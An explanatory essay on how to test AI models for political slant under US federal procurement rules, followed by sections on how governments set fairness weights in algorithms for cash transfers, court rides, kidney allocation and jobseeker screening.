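Truth-seeking is the easier principle to test. A tester can ask questions with known answers and count the errors, and a picture of a Black Founding Father would count as one. If the model gives probabilities, the tester can also measure how well it acknowledges uncertainty, because claims it makes with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. But someone first has to decide which questions have settled answers. The order counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. Both are political ideas that researchers also study, and a truthful model has to report what those studies found.

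A ban on intentional judgements is much harder to test, because a model's answers don't show what its developer intended. A slant could come from deliberate tuning, the training data or the tastes of the people who rated the model's answers. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) avoids this problem. Its test is whether the model systematically favours one side when the user has not requested a particular perspective, which can be checked from the answers alone.

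The department thus applied to political views the kind of test that the April order rejects for race and sex, one based on unequal effects regardless of intent. The two positions can be consistent, since a buyer can reject a slanted product without accusing anyone of breaking the law. But if an unequal outcome is weak evidence of racial discrimination, it is also weak evidence of political bias. The department's clause requires vendors to test for both demographic and ideological bias.

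The federal documents describe two ways to measure slant. In a prompt-pair test, the tester sends two requests that differ only in their politics, such as requests for essays for and against stricter gun laws, and compares the answers. The other method uses both straightforward and ambiguous questions to see whether a model answers the straightforward ones plainly and admits doubt on the ambiguous ones.

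Even with the same prompts, testers can reach opposite verdicts if they compare different features of the answers. The figures for these two models are invented:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the essay for the left / for the right | 95% / 95% | 95% / 75% |
| Adds unrequested counterarguments to essays for the left / for the right | 20% / 60% | 40% / 40% |

X is neutral and Y favours the left if the tester counts refusals, but the results are reversed if the tester counts unrequested counterarguments. An overall score needs a weight for each measure, and no federal definition provides these weights. A questionnaire that makes a model choose between political statements might rank the two differently again. Wang and colleagues note earlier research finding that multiple-choice answers do not necessarily match how models behave in other uses.

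The results of small tests are noisy. Suppose a tester requests 100 essays for each side and the model writes 95 for one and 90 for the other. If the model treated both sides alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. With 1,000 requests for each side, chance would almost never produce a gap of 5 percentage points.

A larger sample cannot resolve a conflict between the two principles. If more of one party's popular claims are false, a truthful model will reject more of them and look biased, just as an accurate detector of false news removes more posts from one side. Prompt pairs therefore work best for requests for arguments or creative writing, where neither side has a correct answer. Testers should score factual questions on accuracy alone.

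The choice of topics also affects the result. A model might treat the two main US parties alike and still dismiss views that neither party holds, although the Energy Department's definition covers "any" viewpoint. Taken literally, that definition would require a model to be neutral about slavery or political violence. In practice, a tester has to make a political judgement about which disagreements are respectable enough to test.

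### Arguments over the federal rules

Supporters can point to real failures. Gemini's pictures were false, and experiments by Wang and colleagues show that ordinary instructions to avoid bias can make a model deny facts about race and sex. Civil servants may use the same model to draft thousands of letters or summaries, so a hidden slant would spread widely. The government is also spending public money, and any buyer can reasonably ask what it is getting. Most of the minimum disclosures in the budget office's guidance are documents developers commonly produce already, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and known risks. Agencies should avoid asking for a model's weights, the numbers inside it that are set during training.

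Under the guidance, the importance of neutrality also depends on how a model is used. A tool for summarising cybersecurity incidents, for example, needs truthfulness more than ideological balance. Agencies can ask for more information about models that the public will use, including any changes a vendor made to comply with foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act.

The main objection is that the order is itself partisan. A neutral rule would name dogmas from both left and right or name none, but the order names only DEI. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that when Trump signed it, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A vendor could reasonably conclude that it would lose contracts for a slant to the left but not for one to the right. Nothing in the Energy Department's definition supports that conclusion, but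 a company that sells to the whole government has to consider how the least even-handed official might read its contract.

The vagueness of the rules makes this worse. Baker Botts, a law firm, wrote that the GSA's early draft gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. The federal government might treat companies' tests for demographic bias as ideology, even as state laws increasingly require such tests. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for whatever officials dislike.

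The same article reports some relief at the final clause. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, said the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought an official could still use the remaining language to pressure a vendor, but with less room than under the drafts.

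Under the final clause, the government can suspend a model at any time. If it cancels a contract because a model broke the rules, the executive order makes the vendor pay for removing the model, although the GSA has now capped that cost at 25% of the value of the affected order. Developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a company worried about federal contracts might also change what private users see, even though the executive order says the government should be hesitant to regulate the private market.

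One advantage of secret tests is that vendors can't train their models to pass them. Scores on a published test would soon stop being a good measure of neutrality, as Goodhart's law predicts. But a vendor can't contest a result if it doesn't know how the government reached it. The government could publish its scoring rules, its list of topics and a sample of questions, and keep the remaining questions secret. Outsiders could then check whether the government penalises a slant to the right as heavily as a slant to the left.

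The Energy Department's definition is the best of the federal versions because it names no ideology and a tester can apply it to either side. It would be better if it exempted factual questions and specified whose disagreements count. The GSA could add such details, since it still has to put its clause through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

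## Setting the weights: cash transfers, court rides and kidneys

A tester who scores an AI model for political slant needs a weight for each measure, just as Facebook needed one for comments and a bail court needs one for missed reoffenders. Researchers and officials have tried to find such weights by inferring them from existing policy, asking the public, and negotiating with the people affected. Some scholars doubt that anyone can state these weights before seeing the decisions they lead to.

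### Weights implied by Mexico's cash transfers

In 1997 Mexico's government started PROGRESA, which paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (then about $20) if they kept up doctor's visits or school attendance. Within poor communities, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on income, housing, occupation, indigenous language and other characteristics. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight inferred the weights on different households that would justify this ranking in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022). The Review of Economic Studies later accepted a revised version, *What Do Policies Value?* (2025).

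A household may rank high because it would gain more from the money or because officials favour households like it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transfer does 20 units of good for an indigenous family and 10 for a non-indigenous family of the same size, and that each additional child raises the non-indigenous family's benefit by 2 units. With equal weights, the non-indigenous family would need five more children to rank equally. If the actual score ranks them equally after two more, the relative weight w on the indigenous family must satisfy w × 20 = 14, so w is 0.7. Indigenous families still get priority, but less than their larger gains would justify.

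The full method applies the same reasoning to thousands of households and several kinds of gain:

value of paying a household = household's weight × (gain in consumption + a × gain in schooling + b × gain in health + C).

Here a and b are the weights on schooling and health relative to consumption, and C is the value of paying the household even if nothing measurable changes. A statistical procedure finds the numbers that best reproduce the official order, allowing for some mistakes in that order.

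The gains came from a randomised trial in 506 villages, of which 320 joined the programme in 1998 and 186 had to wait until 2000. The analysis covered 6,642 households, each with at least one child aged five or under and one aged 6 to 16. A machine-learning method estimated how the effects differed between households. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 14% and reduced sickness by 0.18 days per young child. Indigenous households gained more consumption than others.

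| | Effect on priority | Effect on implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 47% higher | 12% lower |
| One more household member | 14% higher | 6% higher |
| Income 10% higher | 2% lower | 1% lower |

The estimate for indigenous households is fairly uncertain, with a plausible range from about 4% to 19% lower. If the programme had weighted all households equally, indigenous ones would have had a much larger advantage in the ranking, and average consumption would have been about 2% higher.

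This doesn't show that officials cared less about indigenous families. They built the score to identify poor households, not to predict who would gain most, so they may not have known about the difference. Björkegren and colleagues make the same point and suggest that officials who dislike the implied weights could use them to correct the policy.

The answer also depends on what the analyst puts into the formula. The method gives no value to any outcome left out. If officials favour a race and the analyst omits race, the preference may show up as a preference for some level of income. Measuring consumption in logarithms makes a 10% gain count equally for a rich and a poor household, although it is worth fewer pesos to the poor one. Another scale would change the weights. The weights on health and schooling were too imprecise to be of much use. The best estimate for health was negative, which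 would mean counting better child health as a harm.

Still, the method can show how a technical revision changes a policy's priorities. A new poverty score in 2003 implied nearly equal weights for indigenous and other households, but much less extra weight for poorer households than before. The researchers also calculated that a programme designed solely to improve school attendance would have favoured richer households.

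In 2021 the researchers asked 315 Mexican residents how they would prioritise families. The residents' answers implied household weights similar to those in the original policy, with a clear difference only for the age of the household head. But the residents valued preventing a child's sick day at about a third of a day's consumption, which the policy's ranking did not reflect.

### Asking the public about rides to court

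A survey can also guide a programme that doesn't exist yet. When a defendant in the United States misses a court date, the judge often issues a warrant that can lead to weeks or months in jail. Some defendants miss court because they have no way to get there, so a public defender's office might pay for rides. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) uses 22,283 cases from Santa Clara County, California, to examine how such an office should choose whom to help.

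The obvious method is to offer rides where each dollar raises attendance most. If a ride costs $5 a mile and always gets the client to court, this method favours people who live near the courthouse. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away, so with a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

The researchers added a penalty for such gaps to the objective:

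average value of the outcomes − λ × (sum of each group's distance from average spending).

The first part can include more than attendance. For example, a court appearance might count for more if the client often meets the police and so is more likely to be jailed on an open warrant. The weight λ, which can differ between groups, represents how much attendance the office would give up to spend more evenly.

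Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office has $4,000 to spend on court rides for 1,000 clients who live near the court and 1,000 who live far away. A ride costs $10 for a near client and $20 for a far one, and every five rides lead to one more court appearance.

| | Spending per near client | Spending per far client | Additional appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | $4.00 | $0 | 80 |
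| Halfway to equal spending | $3.00 | $1.00 | 70 |
| Equal spending | $2.00 | $2.00 | 60 |
| Equal number of rides | $1.33 | $2.67 | 53 |

Narrowing the spending gap by a dollar means five fewer court appearances. An office willing to give up more than five appearances for each dollar should equalise spending, and one willing to give up fewer should ignore the gap. Real choices are less extreme because rides help some people more than others. The office can start by moving money away from the near clients who would benefit least, so a moderate weight on equal spending narrows the gap without closing it.

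The researchers asked 136 Americans how they would divide the rides in an imaginary county, half Black and half white, where Black residents live further from the court. Respondents saw how many people each option would keep out of jail. Most accepted keeping fewer people out of jail to provide more rides for Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted Black clients to get about half the rides, but opinions varied widely within each party.

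An office that adopted the survey average would disappoint many people on both sides of it. The survey question was also about rides, while the objective is measured in dollars, and the table shows that providing an equal number of rides requires spending more on the far group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked about rides to keep the question simple. Their method can use either goal, but an office couldn't copy a weight directly from one to the other. It would also need legal advice, since US law sometimes forbids optimising for equality between protected groups.

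The researchers asked survey respondents about concrete results rather than an abstract value for λ, just as respondents to the detention survey compared jail with being a victim of crime. This matters because standard rules may not reflect what an official wants. In an artificial population where one group gained less from rides, the researchers assumed an official with a moderate preference for equality. The best policy for that official differed from the policies that maximised attendance, equalised spending or equalised false negative rates. Choosing people at random treated the groups equally but wasted rides on people who did not benefit.

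No one had measured how much rides help, so the researchers also simulated trials that could do so. An ordinary randomised trial assigns rides by a fixed rule, while an adaptive trial changes the assignments as results come in, offering more rides to people who seem likely to benefit. In simulations based on the Santa Clara clients, adaptive trials produced better outcomes for participants and often led to a good policy sooner. Adding the equality goal did not raise the researchers' upper limit on how many participants a trial would need, since an office can calculate its spending on each group without an experiment. The programme was hypothetical, and some earlier research on medical appointments found that untargeted rides may not improve attendance.

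### Negotiating who gets a kidney

The United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys more slowly. Patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked out the new system together between 2004 and 2014, according to the Russell Sage Foundation, which published David Robinson's book about the process, *Voices in the Code*. They had to weigh the claims of people who had waited longest against the extra years of life that a kidney could give someone else.

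One proposal matched kidneys to patients by age. Stanford HAI reports that the federal government objected, arguing that such explicit use of age violated the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal funds. Public comments supported this objection. One patient with polycystic kidney disease had kept their own kidneys working for longer through healthy habits, so they would be older when they needed a transplant. Favouring younger recipients would penalise them for those habits.

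A later version, released for public comment in September 2012, reserved the best kidneys for the patients expected to gain the most years of life from them. The committee responsible estimated that this would add 8,380 years of life annually. Critics still called it age discrimination, but the new system took effect on 4 December 2014, according to Data & Society's *Databite No. 140*, a talk with Robinson.

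As Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, explain, the system ranks donated kidneys by their risk of failure. For the best 20%, it gives priority to patients with the longest predicted survival after a transplant. Predicted survival plays no part in allocating the other kidneys, for which waiting time matters much more. The prediction uses age, diabetes, previous transplants and time on dialysis. For a patient on dialysis who is over 25, has no diabetes and has never had a transplant, the raw score is

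0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1),

and a lower score means longer expected survival. After three years on dialysis, a 35-year-old scores 0.91 and a 60-year-old 2.08. A 35-year-old with diabetes scores 1.88, so the healthier 60-year-old still ranks lower.

The objections reduced the influence of age but did not remove it. Officials stopped matching by age but kept it as one of four inputs to a prediction that affects a fifth of the kidneys. For those kidneys, the patient with polycystic disease would still be at a disadvantage. The 20% limit works as a weight because it determines how far extra years of life can override a long wait. The number was not derived from a theory, and Dale and colleagues say it needs more careful evaluation. But people who would be affected by it had at least debated the trade-off, whereas the UK liver score's five-year cap came from a shortage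 of data.

People negotiated openly for ten years about the main trade-off in kidney allocation and still overlooked a harmful choice in one of the underlying formulas. The index that rates donors' kidneys originally assigned a 20% higher risk of failure to kidneys from Black donors, other things being equal. Nobody had identified a biological reason for the difference, but the higher risk rating led hospitals to discard more of these kidneys. Later analysis found that dropping race barely affected the index's ability to rank kidneys by risk, which fell from 0.640 to 0.639 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

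Few agencies could spend a decade on a formula, and this one is still disputed. Giorgakis (2025), in *Fixing a Mismatch*, again argues for aligning kidney allocation with age.

### Can people know their values in advance?

The political scientist Charles Lindblom would have expected the participants to learn what they valued by arguing over specific proposals. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. Under what he called the "root" method, the official would first rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, and then work out which policy serves them best. Officials using the "branch" method, or muddling through, compare a few possible policies and settle their values as they choose, according to a University of Utah summary.

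Lindblom thought that officials muddle through and that nothing else is practicable. How much people value one thing over another depends on how much of each they would gain or lose. Someone may care more about accurate decisions than fast ones and still refuse to wait a year for a slightly more accurate one. People can't work out how much delay to accept from a general ranking of accuracy above speed. They find out only by comparing actual options, which is also why they can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. Liu and colleagues give the example of US housing vouchers, where the priority categories reflect a loose mix of ideas about health needs, local ties and who deserves help.

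This is a problem for algorithms, which usually need an objective before they can begin. Narayanan argues that if officials have no principled way to provide one, whoever pushes hardest may get the one they prefer. Or the decision may fall to engineers, who have no authority to make it and may choose whatever is technically convenient.

Narayanan goes further, arguing that algorithmic fairness is a category error. On this view, fairness belongs to the whole way an institution makes decisions, including its staff, its appeals process and the options it never considered, rather than to the algorithm alone. One hiring tool that rated applicants from videos gave much higher scores when testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Such a tool could pass an audit for racial bias and still be a demeaning way to choose staff, because it doesn't measure whether applicants can do the job.

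Some disputes also have no technical answer. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose areas by cost and efficiency. A fairness definition could permit a gap of any size, but Narayanan sees how far a company should make up for past injustice as a question for democratic politics.

"Category error" overstates the case. Researchers found the racial disparity in the US hospital score by studying the algorithm's statistics, and they reduced it by changing only what the algorithm predicted. Narayanan accepts that statistical measures can warn of discrimination but objects to treating them as constraints to satisfy. The essay recommends stating an algorithm's goals in a form the public can read, with a process for revising them as people see what each model would do.

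*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which Narayanan also co-wrote, is a broader attack on decisions based on predictions about individuals. It argues that systems for making such decisions share flaws that technology can't easily fix, and that people should consider each system illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids them. According to the abstract of the 2024 version, the approach fails "on its own terms", meaning that the flaws undermine the benefits developers promise. On their website AI as Normal Technology, two of the paper's authors list 27 questions for critics and developers to ask about a system.

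The authors illustrate their alternative with Covid vaccines. One study argued that when vaccines were scarce, giving them to the most socially active people would save far more lives than giving them to the oldest, because it would slow the spread. But that policy would also reward people for mixing, and it would neglect a duty to protect the frail. The authors think the actual US policy did well at accommodating several values at once.

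Requiring developers to justify their systems is reasonable when a prediction can lead to someone losing their liberty or income. But an agency that rejects an algorithm still has to make decisions, and its existing method deserves the same scrutiny, as Amsterdam's did.

### Adding up accuracy and fairness

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, defends combining different aims in one number. The argument adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Imagine one judge who cares only about accuracy and another who cares only about fairness. Suppose that whenever both judges are indifferent between two gambles, the overall verdict must be indifferent too. It then follows that

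overall value = constant + (weight 1 × value of the accuracy achieved) + (weight 2 × value of the fairness achieved).

The same holds for any number of measures. The theorem does not determine the weights, and Kinney thinks people should settle them through moral and political debate.

The condition about gambles is open to question. Suppose one coin toss produces an algorithm that is either both accurate and fair or neither, while another produces one that is either accurate but unfair or fair but inaccurate. Each judge has an even chance of satisfaction in both cases, so the overall verdict must treat the gambles as equal. A cautious official might prefer the second because it never produces an algorithm that fails on both counts. Kinney discusses a related objection by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who think we should judge gambles by how people fare once the uncertainty is over.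 Kinney replies that their argument has force for real people, because one person's gains can't make up for another's losses, but not for imaginary judges who each represent one measure.

That reply doesn't help the cautious official, but Kinney also allows terms that depend on accuracy and fairness together. A penalty for failing on both would capture the official's preference. But with enough such terms, the formula can fit almost any preference, so the theorem rules out less than it appears to.

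Choosing the scales is also a value judgement. When Kinney applied the formula to COMPAS, the recidivism score came out best for someone who cared only about equal error rates, even though it is notorious for unequal ones. It received 6.90 for its error-rate gap and 2.18 for one measure of accuracy. When Kinney used a logarithmic scale for the gap on the same data, the 6.90 fell to 1.93 and COMPAS looked best to someone who cared only about accuracy.

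Kinney's formula can accommodate Lindblom's point that a thing's value depends on how much of it one already has, because the scales can be curved. But people can't use it to find out what their weights are before they have faced any choices. Even so, an agency that declines to state its weights will still favour some people over others when it ranks them. PROGRESA's score had no stated lower weight for indigenous families, but its results were consistent with one, and nobody could debate that weight until researchers had calculated it.

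Officials could set weights indirectly by comparing a few concrete policies, as the respondents did with court rides, and picking one. Analysts could then calculate the weights that policy implies and publish them. If the weights proved hard to defend, the officials could choose again.

### When reaching more people beats better prediction

Weights matter most when there is too little to go round, but an agency can sometimes increase the supply. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare spending money on a better algorithm with spending it on reaching more people. They measure success by the share of the worst-off people whom a programme finds, and define

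prediction-access ratio = gain from reaching more people / gain from better prediction.

An agency should expand access rather than improve prediction if the ratio of their benefits is higher than the ratio of their costs. For instance, suppose a programme wants to find the worst-off 15% of people and can screen 15% of the population, and its predictions explain 20% of the variation in outcomes. In the researchers' basic model, where outcomes and errors follow bell curves, screening one more percentage point of the population finds another 1.7% of the worst-off, while explaining one more percentage point of the variation finds another 0.6%. The ratio of benefits is about 2.8, so expanding access is the better choice unless it costs more than 2.8 times as much as improving prediction.

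Better prediction helps most at the two extremes. If an agency is choosing almost at random, even a crude model helps a great deal. If its predictions are already nearly perfect and it can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find, further improvements remove the last mistakes. Most real programmes fall in between. When an agency has a reasonable model but can screen only a tiny fraction of the people in need, expanding access is far more valuable than improving prediction.

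The researchers tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, about 15% of whose spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. In a town with 1,000 new jobseekers, 150 of them heading for long-term unemployment, results like theirs would mean:

| Jobseekers contacted | Long-term unemployed found | Share found |
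|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 28% |
| 250 | 84 | 56% |
| 400 | about 112 | 75% |

A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer at-risk people than the complex model. An agency might therefore do better to use the tree, which caseworkers can understand, and spend the savings on contacting more people.

This calculation assumes that contacting someone unnecessarily does no harm. That is plausible for an offer of job counselling, but not for Amsterdam's welfare investigations, where investigating more applicants would have meant investigating more innocent people. The calculation also counts everyone found, whether or not they are helped, and hiring more caseworkers achieves little if the counselling doesn't work.

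*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that the size of the budget also affects how unequally a priority rule treats people. The paper compares strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with fixed shares for each category. Suppose that groups X and Y each contain 100 people, and that 75 people in X and 25 in Y have high needs, while the rest have lower needs.

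| | 150 places | 100 places |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking: people served in X / Y | 87.5 / 62.5 | 75 / 25 |
| Fixed shares of 60% and 40%: people served in X / Y | 82.5 / 67.5 | 55 / 45 |

When the budget falls from 150 places to 100, strict ranking raises group X's advantage from 1.4 times to 3 times, even though the rule and everyone's needs stay the same. With more categories, the advantage can grow without limit as places become scarcer. Fixed shares keep the advantage at 1.2 times, but with 100 places they leave out 40 people with high needs while serving 40 with lower needs.
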